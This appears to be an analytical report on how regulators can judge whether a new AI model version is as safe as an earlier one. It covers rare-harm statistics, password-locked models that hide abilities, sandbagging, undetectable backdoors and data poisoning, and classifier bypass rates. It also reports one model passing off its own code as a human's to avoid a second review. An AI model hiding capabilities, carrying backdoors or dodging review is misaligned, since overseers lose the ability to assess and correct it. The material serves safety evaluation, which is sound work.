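None of these methods works through an interface that returns only text or token probabilities. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Opus 5 show the kind of access outside evaluators now get. The Institute had a pre-release snapshot without classifiers and could read the model's full written reasoning. In its published account, it describes tests of behavior and doesn't mention access to activations or weights.

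The average difference and the crosscoder require activations from both versions on the same text. A regulator could send the text to the developer and receive the activations, but the files would be large. For the 200 million tokens that Kassem and colleagues used, storing the activations from one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 1.6 terabytes per model, at two bytes per number. The regulator would also have to trust that the activations came from the right models.

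Steering requires more access, because the tester has to alter the activations while the model runs. Estimating the miss rate requires still more, because someone has to train altered copies. Neither requires the regulator to hold a copy of the weights. Its staff could work on the developer's machines, which would reduce the risk of theft. They would need to choose the texts and experiments themselves and be able to confirm, for instance from a digital fingerprint of the files, that the weights they examined were the ones in public use. The developer would also have to keep the reference model's weights after withdrawing it from service, because its old test scores and transcripts contain no activations to compare.

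## What do passed tests say about capabilities nobody tested?

Every comparison described so far covers only the prompts, tasks or texts that a tester chose, but a regulator also has to worry about everything else the new version can do. No metric measures an untested ability. Some metrics can predict one if the new version resembles earlier models in the relevant way, but they cannot show whether it does.

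Tests can miss a danger in three ways. A harmful output may be too rare to appear even in a test designed to catch it, testers may fail to elicit an ability the model has, or nobody may have written a test for the ability. Running more trials helps only with rare outputs, and better elicitation helps only with abilities testers already have in mind.

### Harmful outputs too rare to appear in a test

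If a model produces a harmful output with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves open at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statistical rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 500 after 1,500 clean trials. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

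Drug regulators ask for this calculation when a suspected side effect never appeared in the trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The calculation also applies to subgroups, but gives a much weaker limit. If only 3,000 of three million test prompts concern viruses, the limit for virus prompts is one in a thousand.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. In AI testing, a judge model often checks the outputs for harm. If it catches only a share *s* of the harmful outputs, the upper limit on their rate after *n* trials with none detected rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*sn*). A judge that misses half of them therefore doubles the number of trials needed to reach the same limit. The trials also have to be independent,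 and rewordings of one request are not.

Comparing two versions is even harder. Suppose the reference model produces a harmful output once in ten million prompts and the new version once in a million. If a tester gives each version a million prompts, there is a one-in-three chance that neither produces a harmful output. The tester would then report two perfect scores, even though the new version produces harmful outputs ten times as often.

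Extrapolation can get more out of a small sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if it has not yet produced one. Their method works as follows:

1. For each of, say, 1,000 test prompts, measure the probability of the harmful output, either by sampling many answers or from the model's token probabilities.
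2. Take the ten prompts with the highest probabilities.
3. Fit a curve to them. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability for the worst prompt in *n*, the curve is −ln *Q*(*n*) = *Cn*⁻ᵏ, where *C* and *k* are constants.
4. Extend the curve to the number of prompts expected after release.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. Smaller probabilities matter too, because they add up. A thousand prompts with a 0.1% chance each have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

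Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. In most of these experiments they tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less compute than sampling full answers. Across their tests of the single worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

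A tenfold error is tolerable when a developer is deciding whether a launch needs another safeguard, but too large for showing that two versions are equivalent. If the forecasts for two versions are each off by a factor of ten in opposite directions, the estimated ratio between them is off by a factor of 100. Using the same prompts for both versions should cancel some of the error. The forecasts are also based on the assumption that prompts after release will resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a new model, and that they did not study how accurate the forecasts remain after such shifts.

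The curve also depends on a gradual progression from safe prompts to dangerous ones. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one secret phrase, the probabilities for all other prompts don't reveal the misbehavior.

### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

Testers can elicit an ability in three main ways. They can improve the prompt, for example by adding worked examples. They can give the model tools and a scaffold, which is software that runs the model in a loop so it can act, see the result and act again. Or they can fine-tune the model, training it further on good answers or rewarding it for correct ones.

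*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when asked. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, as long as the prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, the prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. Under this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because someone may later find a better prompt. The definition also leaves out abilities that only fine-tuning would bring out. A regulator has to count those if outsiders can download the weights or pay to fine-tune the model.

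To study hidden abilities, the researchers built models whose true abilities they knew. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. One model with 7 billion parameters could write good code, but without the password it imitated a model with 1 billion parameters. A tester without the password could easily conclude that the two models were equivalent.

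The researchers then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each subject had its own password.

Recovery was less reliable without good examples. Testers who can recognise a right answer but not write one can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct attempts. This often worked, but it failed on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak model, because the locked model then produced too few correct attempts to reward.

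Examples from a weaker model raised the locked model's performance above the weaker model's, but often left it far below what the locked model could do. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude. A comparison that uses the reference model's answers to elicit the new version's abilities has the same problem. The error is dangerous because it makes a stronger new version look more like the old one.

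These results probably make elicitation look easier than it is. The researchers had trained the models to be good at the tasks before locking them, and a naturally hidden ability may be harder to elicit. In an experiment with tiny models, those locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they acquired in training. That study involved only ten altered models and one team of auditors, too few to reliably estimate how often auditors would succeed.

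Researchers still rely on artificial locks. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a password-locked model and a version designed to be harder to unlock. Further training makes the second model's internal activity, as well as its answers, differ when the password is missing.

### Do equally good versions gain equally from the same effort?

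Elicitation can greatly affect performance even when nobody has hidden a capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how academics report AI capabilities, cites METR's finding that on some agentic tasks, performance varied much more with elicitation than with model version.

Users can also keep improving a model's performance after its release. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports a 40% improvement in cybersecurity performance from simple modifications that took eight hours on one graphics processor or less than $36 of computation. The methods needed no expert because many hacking tasks have a clear sign of success that the system can use to improve itself. A pre-release score is therefore a lower limit on what users will achieve.

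If changing the scaffold raised every version's score equally, comparing scores would still be fair. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested this with five models, three scaffolds and a set of tasks for general assistants, such as finding a fact online and combining it with figures from a file. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with a basic loop and 84% with a scaffold that used separate instances of the model as planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5 gained less than two points from the same change, so it went from leading Opus by about 20 points to trailing it by about six.

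The basic loop also came with somewhat different tools, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gain. The Opus figures exclude runs that a software fault disrupted. If those runs count as failures, the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds falls from 28 points to 14. On the harder tasks, Opus 4.7 depended on the scaffold at least as much as the two smaller Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend on it less.

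Anthropic found a small example of unequal gains in two models with nearly the same overall index, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both had to predict how well RNA sequences would perform an unknown function and then design better ones. When both models worked from scratch, Opus 5 did modestly better. When Anthropic gave each model eight scored reports of earlier attempts and more time, Opus 5 fell slightly behind on every measure but one. Each model had only eight runs in each condition, and the differences were small, so the result is only suggestive.

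Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence, though only for small models. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model, each pretrained differently, and fine-tuned them all the same way. For each of the 1,225 pairs, they checked whether the variant that scored better before fine-tuning also scored better afterwards. The table shows how often it did.

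| Task | Score on the same task | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense reasoning | 57% | 33% |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 77% | 38% |
| Answering from memory | 47% | 35% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so for answering from memory, a better score before fine-tuning did not help predict which variant would be better afterwards. Lower perplexity was misleading on all three tasks. The variants differed in their pretraining methods, so they probably had less in common than two versions built on the same base model would. But Zeng and colleagues also found that predictions are least reliable when the fine-tuned models perform similarly, which is the case that matters for equivalence.

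Model rankings differ between benchmarks partly because some models have had more practice with a type of question. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), the same models ranked differently on two mathematics benchmarks. The rankings agreed much better after every model received the same round of reinforcement learning, which needed no separate training examples.

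A comparison of versions should include scores from before and after preparation. Testers should put equal effort into finding the best set-up for each version. Using the same prompt and scaffold for both is not enough if the developer spent months tuning that scaffold for the reference model. Starace suggests trying at least one alternative scaffold, which takes less work and can reveal whether a score depends heavily on the original choice.

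### From tested abilities to untested ones

Better elicitation does not help with an ability that nobody thought to elicit. To say anything about such an ability, a developer has to infer it from the abilities that testers did measure. The argument goes like this:

1. Among past models, tested and untested abilities have risen together.
2. The same relationship holds for the new version.
3. The new version and the reference model have equal scores on the tests.
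4. Their untested abilities are therefore equal too.

The history of AI gives the first premise some support, since among models from different years, those that are better at one skill are usually better at others. But researchers can calculate this correlation only for abilities that someone has tested, so the argument assumes that untested abilities behave similarly.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) makes the best case that test results can predict performance on new tasks. The method rates how much each task demands of general abilities such as knowledge and reasoning, and rates each model's abilities on the same scales. Comparing the two predicts how the model will do on each new question. Across 15 language models and 63 tasks, these predictions were better than those of systems trained directly on past results, especially for new tasks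 and new benchmarks. But the method works only if the scales cover what the new task demands. It also predicts what a model will do under similar elicitation, so it would not reveal an ability the model shows only when given a password.

Even if the first two premises are true, equal test scores imply only similar untested abilities. Suppose the correlation between a tested and an untested ability is *r*, and the untested ability has a standard deviation of σ across models. For two otherwise unrelated models with the same test score, the difference in the untested ability has a standard deviation of

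$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9 this is 0.62σ. If σ covers models from several years, that is a large difference.

The second premise is weaker than the first, because a developer can break the relationship by training for the tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes choosing pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. The resulting models did very well on those benchmarks, but their broader abilities suffered. The researchers had matched the documents to practice questions and removed overlaps with the real test, so this result did not require cheating.

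In this case the tests overstate the model's general capability, which is a problem for customers but not usually for safety. Tests that understate capability are more dangerous. For example, a developer could remove documents that resemble a virology benchmark but leave other virology in the training data. The new version might then match the reference model's benchmark score despite having more knowledge of viruses.

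Test results can also fail to predict untested capabilities when nobody has targeted a test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, launched in April 2026, is a general-purpose model, but Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, call it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained it on such tasks, and the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues describe a step change over earlier models in its ability to develop exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. They were most worried by its ability to combine several partial attacks into a complete one.

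Moderate gains on each step of a task can produce a large gain on the whole task. If an attack has five steps and a model succeeds at each half the time, it completes the attack 3% of the time. At 80% per step, that rises to 33%. A further rise to 85% per step might fall within an equivalence margin, but it raises the success rate of the whole attack from 33% to 44%.

Results on ExploitBench fit this pattern. The test uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. Each model made 410 attempts, and the test counts how many of 16 milestones the model reached on the way to full control.

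| Model | Average milestones, with reminders to keep trying | Complete exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.1 | 99 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.8 | 132 |

Opus 5 reached less than twice as many milestones as Opus 4.8 but completed about fifty times as many exploits. Mythos 5 reached 7% more milestones than Opus 5 but completed a third more exploits.

A new skill can appear between two versions of a model with the same name, and testing the earlier version cannot reveal it. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month after the launch. In three of ten attempts, the newer version completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before.

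### Backdoors that no test can find

The obstacles so far have been practical, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some models can have hidden behavior that more testing would not reveal. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on all the bank's tests, but the company can secretly get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it.

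The first of the two constructions uses digital signatures, the codes that prove who wrote an electronic message. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. A dishonest trainer can add a signature check to any finished classifier. If an input contains a valid signature in details that look unimportant, the classifier gives the answer the key holder wants. On all other inputs, it behaves exactly as before.

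A regulator could query both the original classifier and the backdoored one as many times as any realistic computer allows. Finding even one input on which they differ would still require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Every practical test of behavior would therefore find the two versions equivalent, even though an outsider can control the output of one. Some further training might not remove the backdoor either, since the researchers show how to make this kind survive it.

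The guarantee for the signature construction covers only a tester who is limited to sending queries, and someone who could read the network might notice the added check. In the second construction, the trainer follows the normal procedure but secretly chooses numbers that are supposed to be random. This is undetectable even to a tester who has all the weights and training data. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple types of network, and the proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers think.

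The theorem applies to a trainer who deliberately builds a backdoor into a classifier. It does not show that ordinary training produces such backdoors, that large language models contain them, or how well an ability might be hidden by accident. It does rule out any practical test of behavior that would work for every possible model, including one whose trainer wants to deceive the tester. So a regulator who suspects deception has to examine how the developer trained the model. One option the researchers discuss is for the developer to prove that it ran the agreed training procedure, using random numbers it did not choose.

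Many backdoors come from data poisoning, in which an attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger with a bad response. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of such examples cannot create a trigger rule that is impossible to reconstruct. The attack works only if the training procedure can learn the rule from the examples, and in that case a defender with equally many examples can learn it by running the same procedure. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this result.

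The defender in Kaneko's proof already has examples that show which inputs set off the backdoor, but a regulator who doesn't know that a backdoor exists has no such examples. The result also doesn't cover a developer that writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

### What can justify some confidence

Most developers are not trying to plant backdoors, and two successive versions usually have much more in common than two models chosen at random. Several kinds of evidence can therefore make a hidden difference less likely, but none can rule it out.

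One is shared lineage. Take the earlier calculation, in which each skill had its own five-point component besides general ability, and suppose that these components have a correlation of ρ between the two versions. If the versions have equal general ability, the difference between them on an untested skill has a standard deviation of

$$5\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

The result is 7.1 points for unrelated models, where ρ is zero, but only 1.6 points if ρ is 0.95. Testers can check whether two versions are this similar by measuring how much the differences vary across the skills they tested. If the new version is two points better at some and two points worse at others, a ten-point jump elsewhere would be surprising, unless that skill got special training or depends on many steps.

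A record of training changes can show whether any skill got special training. An update that added only poems and customer-service chats is unlikely to have taught a model unpublished facts about viruses. The record is less useful for skills that come from general ability. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, yet Opus 5 completed far more exploits than Opus 4.8.

Random sampling can extend a conclusion from tested tasks to untested ones. Suppose independent experts list 10,000 tasks, and a regulator draws 300 at random after training has finished, so that the developer cannot target them. If the new version is no better than the reference model on any of the 300, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it has improved on less than about 1% of the list. But 1% of the list is still 100 tasks, which could include the most dangerous ones, and the result does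 not cover abilities that the experts failed to imagine. Testers would also need to run each task enough times to notice an improvement.

Fine-tuning both versions in the same way can reveal abilities that ordinary prompts do not. In experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, training on one locked subject usually unlocked the others, so a tester does not need good examples for every dangerous subject. If a few hundred examples sharply improve the new version but not the reference model across many subjects, the new version probably had abilities that the first round of tests missed. If neither improves, that is weaker evidence that the new version has no hidden abilities, because training on a subject that was not locked did little to unlock the others.

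## Which differences between versions matter for risk?

Successive versions of a model differ in many ways, and a regulator has to decide which differences to examine closely. The size of a difference is a poor guide, because a large gain in ability can leave the danger almost unchanged and a small one can double it, depending on what prevents an attacker from succeeding.

### Finding the step that limits an attack

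A regulator can find out which differences count by tracing how the harm would come about:

1. Name a route to harm, such as criminals locking a hospital's computers and demanding a ransom.
2. List the steps that all have to succeed.
3. Estimate an attacker's chance of success at each step with the reference model's help, and find the step with the lowest chance.
4. Ask whether the new version changes that step.

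Suppose an attack has four steps. Three of them succeed 90% of the time and one succeeds 10% of the time, so the whole attack succeeds with probability

$$P = 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \approx 7.3\%.$$

A new version that adds ten percentage points to the weak step doubles this to 14.6%, while one that adds ten points to a strong step raises it only to 8.1%. The score on a benchmark that averaged the four skills would rise by 2.5 points in both cases.

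Adding Δ to a step with probability *p* raises the overall chance by a fraction Δ/*p*. A regulator willing to let the overall chance grow by a tenth of its current value can allow an increase of one percentage point on the weak step, at 10%, but nine points on a strong step at 90%. A single equivalence margin for all benchmarks would be too loose for the weak step or needlessly strict for the strong ones.

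Multiplying the four numbers gives the overall chance of success only if the steps are independent or each number is the chance of success for attackers who got through the earlier steps. Suppose half of all attackers succeed at each of two steps. If the steps are independent, a quarter get through both, but if the same skilled half succeeds each time, half do. A new version can also raise the chance of success at several steps at once, because they all depend on the model's general ability. Adding five percentage points to each of the four steps would raise the overall chance from 7.3% to 12.9%.

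*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extends this calculation to yearly damage. It multiplies the chance of success by the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year and the damage per successful attack. If 100 gangs make two attempts each, a 7.3% chance means about 15 successful attacks a year. If a new version improved no step but saved the gangs enough work to make four attempts each, that number would double to about 29. Ten extra points on the weak step would have the same effect.

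Murray and colleagues estimate the chances by asking experts what a criminal group could do with a model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. They repeat the question for about five levels of difficulty. In their work on cyberattacks, they skip steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time without AI, because making such a step certain to succeed would raise the overall chance by less than 18%. The estimates are still opinions, and experts can need up to a month of part-time work to assess one route. In a small check, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three.

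An attacker may also find a way around the weakest step. If the new version opens a second way past it that also has a 10% chance of working, an attacker who tries both has a 19% chance of getting past the step. The overall chance then rises to 13.9%, but a test of the original four skills would show no change.

A step can also be a bottleneck because of the resources it takes. Murray and colleagues describe a study in which Rodriguez and others count a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of an attack's resources, then measure how much AI reduces the resources needed for that step.

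Claude Mythos 5 improved on Claude Opus 4.8 at this kind of weak step. Anthropic gave both models crashes in the Firefox browser and asked them to turn one into a working exploit. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. Opus 4.8 often got partway but rarely finished. On a test of reproducing known software flaws from a description, the scores were much closer, at 78.1% and 83.8%. For an attack that needs both skills, the improvement in reproducing flaws would multiply the chance of success by only about 1.07, while the improvement in writing exploits would multiply it by about ten. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so a real attack has more steps, and one of those may now be the weakest.

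### Capabilities, propensities and conditions of use

Appendix 1.3 of the EU Code is a useful checklist for this work. Samwald and colleagues list 14 capabilities, ten propensities and 13 conditions of use that could be sources of risk, and they note that the list is incomplete.

Some of the capabilities, such as attacking computer systems or persuading people, supply a step in a particular route to harm, while others, such as planning far ahead or using tools, help with many routes. The list also includes the abilities to evade human oversight and to recognise an evaluation. A gain in either deserves attention even if every other score stays the same, because it makes those scores less trustworthy.

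How much a capability adds to risk depends on what else an attacker lacks. In one of Anthropic's trials, five teams used Mythos 5 to plan a hypothetical biological attack. They reported the most help with delivery and the least with acquisition and production, and every plan had critical gaps. If acquisition and production are what stop most groups, a later version that helped more with delivery would add little risk, but one that improved only at acquisition and production could add much more.

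Propensities affect the risks of misuse and accidents differently. When a person misuses a model, the person supplies the intent, and the propensity that matters most is the model's tendency to refuse. When a model causes harm on its own initiative, the risk depends directly on its propensity to take harmful actions. For example, an AI agent with access to an important database causes an accident if it does something forbidden, nobody stops it, and the damage is lasting. If a new version does something forbidden in one task in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the risk grows tenfold without any gain in capability.

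Some propensities affect several steps at once. Anthropic describes a case in which Mythos 5 tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. A tendency like that makes mistakes harder to catch, so multiplying an average error rate by an average rate of missed errors would understate the risk.

Other propensities change a test score without much changing the risk of misuse. When asked to make the training of a small language model faster, Opus 4.8 achieved a 33-fold speed-up and its predecessor, Opus 4.7, a 51-fold one. Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of further improvements, but its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. Someone misusing Opus 4.8 could tell it to keep going, so a regulator should not treat its lower score as a loss of capability.

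The conditions of use include the model's access to tools, how widely the developer releases it, how closely people supervise it, how easily attackers can remove its safeguards or steal it, and how many people use it. They also include the motivation of attackers and the vulnerability of their targets, both of which can change while the model stays the same. The number of users can matter more for accidents than the model does. A version that makes dangerous mistakes half as often but has four times as many users will cause twice as many accidents.

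### Same weights, different risks

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, so any difference in their risks comes from safeguards and conditions of use. Which one is riskier depends on how the harm would occur.

Fable 5 has the stronger safeguards against cyberattacks by customers. Its classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, the test with flaws from the Chrome browser, after an average of 27 turns. Opus 4.8 handles the flagged requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes it as lacking the reasoning ability to complete them, but it scored 8.8% on the Firefox test, so it sometimes can. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does.

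This conclusion holds only while the classifiers work. If attackers get around them in a share *j* of cases, the expected success rate on the Firefox test is

$$8.8\%\,(1-j) + 88.4\%\,j.$$

With *j* at 1%, the rate is 9.6%, close to Opus 4.8's. With *j* at 10%, it is 16.8%, almost twice as high. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a way past the cyber safeguards for single questions. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack.

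With Mythos 5, Anthropic relies on choosing who can use the model. It also planned a separate programme to give selected biologists Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. This would be a third version of the same model, and its risks would differ from those of the other two.

Fable 5 is the riskier version for harms that grow with wide use. Because it is available to the public, Anthropic had to assess whether a misaligned model could undermine research at other AI companies or distort decisions in major governments, which it had not considered for the restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 did not significantly increase these risks compared with Opus 4.8, which was already on general release.

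If someone steals the weights, the two versions are equally dangerous, because the thief gets the same model without the classifiers. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities this way. A developer that compares the versions only by what customers can do with them would miss this risk.

### Compared with what?

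A regulator that knows how much a risk has changed still needs a standard for deciding whether the change is acceptable. The most obvious standard is that the new version should be no worse than the reference model. The best argument for it is that it is practical to test. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody has good data on how often a given model would cause one, but testers can give two versions the same tasks and compare the results. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that marginal risk, the difference from a baseline, is generally easier to measure than total risk. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also favours comparison for organisations that want to replace an existing process with AI but often cannot tell which decisions were right. European transport regulation has a similar principle, that a new system must be no more dangerous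 than the existing state of the art.

But a version can match its reference and still be too dangerous, and small increases add up over successive updates. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on an online forum, points out that a developer can make each increase look smaller by releasing smaller updates more often, without changing the overall pace. And if ten companies each add 1% to the risk every month, the total rises by about 10% a month.

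An absolute threshold avoids both problems. It limits the risk that people face, however dangerous the previous version was. Murray and colleagues explain that US aviation rules require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. AI developers have no comparable data. They mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that these thresholds are only proxies for the likelihood and severity of harm.

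Developers also use a third standard, that a model should be no more dangerous than what is already available to everyone. If anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, restricting a new one may inconvenience honest users without stopping an attacker. By October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models in a similar way, according to Williams and colleagues. OpenAI, for example, said that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It would do so only if relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would still keep them stronger than the competitor's.

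Williams and colleagues point out that the argument works only if attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. It also fails for many accidents. If one chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, a second one that does the same will harm additional people. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparisons with ordinary tools such as internet search, but not with every other model, because some models without sufficient safeguards already circulate widely.

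The table shows how the standards can disagree. Each percentage is an attacker's chance of success with a given model's help, and the absolute threshold is 3%.

| Reference model | New version | Best model available to everyone | Standard that the new version meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1% | Below the absolute threshold |
| 5% | 4% | 1% | No worse than the reference |
| 1% | 4% | 5% | No worse than what is available |

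In its assessment of novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic called the catastrophic risk from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 "low, but higher than for any previous model". A regulator could accept that risk under an absolute threshold, but not under a rule that the new version be no worse than the last. Anthropic also compared the model with those already available, saying that it did not consider the risk of a state gaining access to it greater than for other models on the market.

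The total risk can be very high even when each developer adds little. In a reply to the forum post, a commenter imagines developers who each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI, with a 10% chance that the first one built is safe. With two developers, the chance of disaster is 86.4%. A third raises it by only 2.9 percentage points, to 89.3%. The commenter was correcting the post's arithmetic, but the example also shows why a small marginal risk doesn't prove safety. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) similarly warns that comparing new models with earlier AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

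One way to prevent this is to compare every version with the same baseline, so that small increases in risk don't become part of the baseline for the next comparison. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. A fixed baseline still doesn't show how much risk is acceptable, so comparing versions is most useful when someone has already judged the reference model's risk acceptable in absolute terms and later versions are compared with that same model.

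### The cost of the two errors

A regulator comparing versions can mistakenly clear one that is materially riskier or delay one that is harmless or even safer. A narrower margin lets fewer risky versions through but delays more harmless ones, unless testers also collect more data. Delay can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. If the old version contributes to two serious accidents a month and the new one to only one, a three-month reassessment leads to three extra accidents.

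Suppose a full reassessment costs *D*, including the cost of delay, and would prevent any increase in risk. The harm would cost *H* if it happened. Clearing a version that raises the yearly chance of harm by δ then costs δ*H* a year on average. If the version stays in use for a year, skipping the reassessment is worthwhile only when δ*H* is no more than *D*, or

$$\delta \le \frac{D}{H}.$$

The table applies this to the four-step attack, with one attempt a year and a reassessment that costs $10 million.

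| Cost of the harm | Largest acceptable rise in the overall chance | Largest acceptable rise on the weak step |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10 points | 13.7 points |
| $1 billion | 1 point | 1.4 points |
| $10 billion | 0.1 points | 0.14 points |

A harm that is ten times as costly needs a margin one-tenth as wide. More attempts a year would narrow the margins further. For the $10 billion harm, a one-sided test at 14% churn would need more than 400,000 questions, even if benchmark points translated directly into success at the weak step. Few dangerous skills have a benchmark near that size, so comparing scores is unlikely to justify skipping the full assessment for the worst harms.

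The calculation uses the average cost of the harm, which can be much higher than the typical cost. If 999 attacks in 1,000 cost $1 million each and the remaining one costs $10 billion, the average is about $11 million. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates risks of this kind and recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately.

The harm from wrongly clearing a version also depends on whether the developer can undo the release. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which it could not have done if people had downloaded the weights. Samwald and colleagues list irreversibility among the features that contribute to a systemic risk, along with speed and the power of a few people to cause disproportionate harm. A regulator should use narrower margins for risks with these features.

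Developers face the same choice when they set their safeguards. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers cautiously so it could release the model sooner, accepting that they would sometimes flag harmless requests. As a result, many legitimate researchers in biology and chemistry got answers from a weaker model.

### Can a gain on one risk make up for a loss on another?

A new version can be safer in one way and more dangerous in another. Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside test of resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. But some of its responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models.

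The argument for allowing a trade is that people care about total harm. If a new version prevents $100 million of fraud and adds $10 million of losses from cyberattacks, keeping the old version leaves people $90 million worse off. The argument is strongest when the gain and the loss involve the same kind of harm. For example, giving defenders early access to a model that finds software flaws may reduce total damage from cyberattacks, even if attackers use it later.

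The case for letting a reduction in one risk offset an increase in another is much weaker when the harms are different. There is no agreed way to weigh less fraud against a slightly higher chance of a pandemic, and the people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the new risk. Developers would also have an incentive to make easy improvements in one area to excuse a dangerous change in another.

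The EU Code limits such trades because Measure 4.1 requires a provider to judge both each identified risk and the overall risk acceptable. A provider therefore cannot use a large fall in the risk of manipulation to offset an unacceptable risk from biological weapons. The overall risk must be judged too because individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable total. For example, if ten independent risks each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%.

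Developers can sometimes repair the loss instead. Anthropic largely corrected Mythos 5's responses about self-harm by changing the system prompt on its own website, claude.ai. A company that uses the same weights with a different system prompt would not automatically get that correction.

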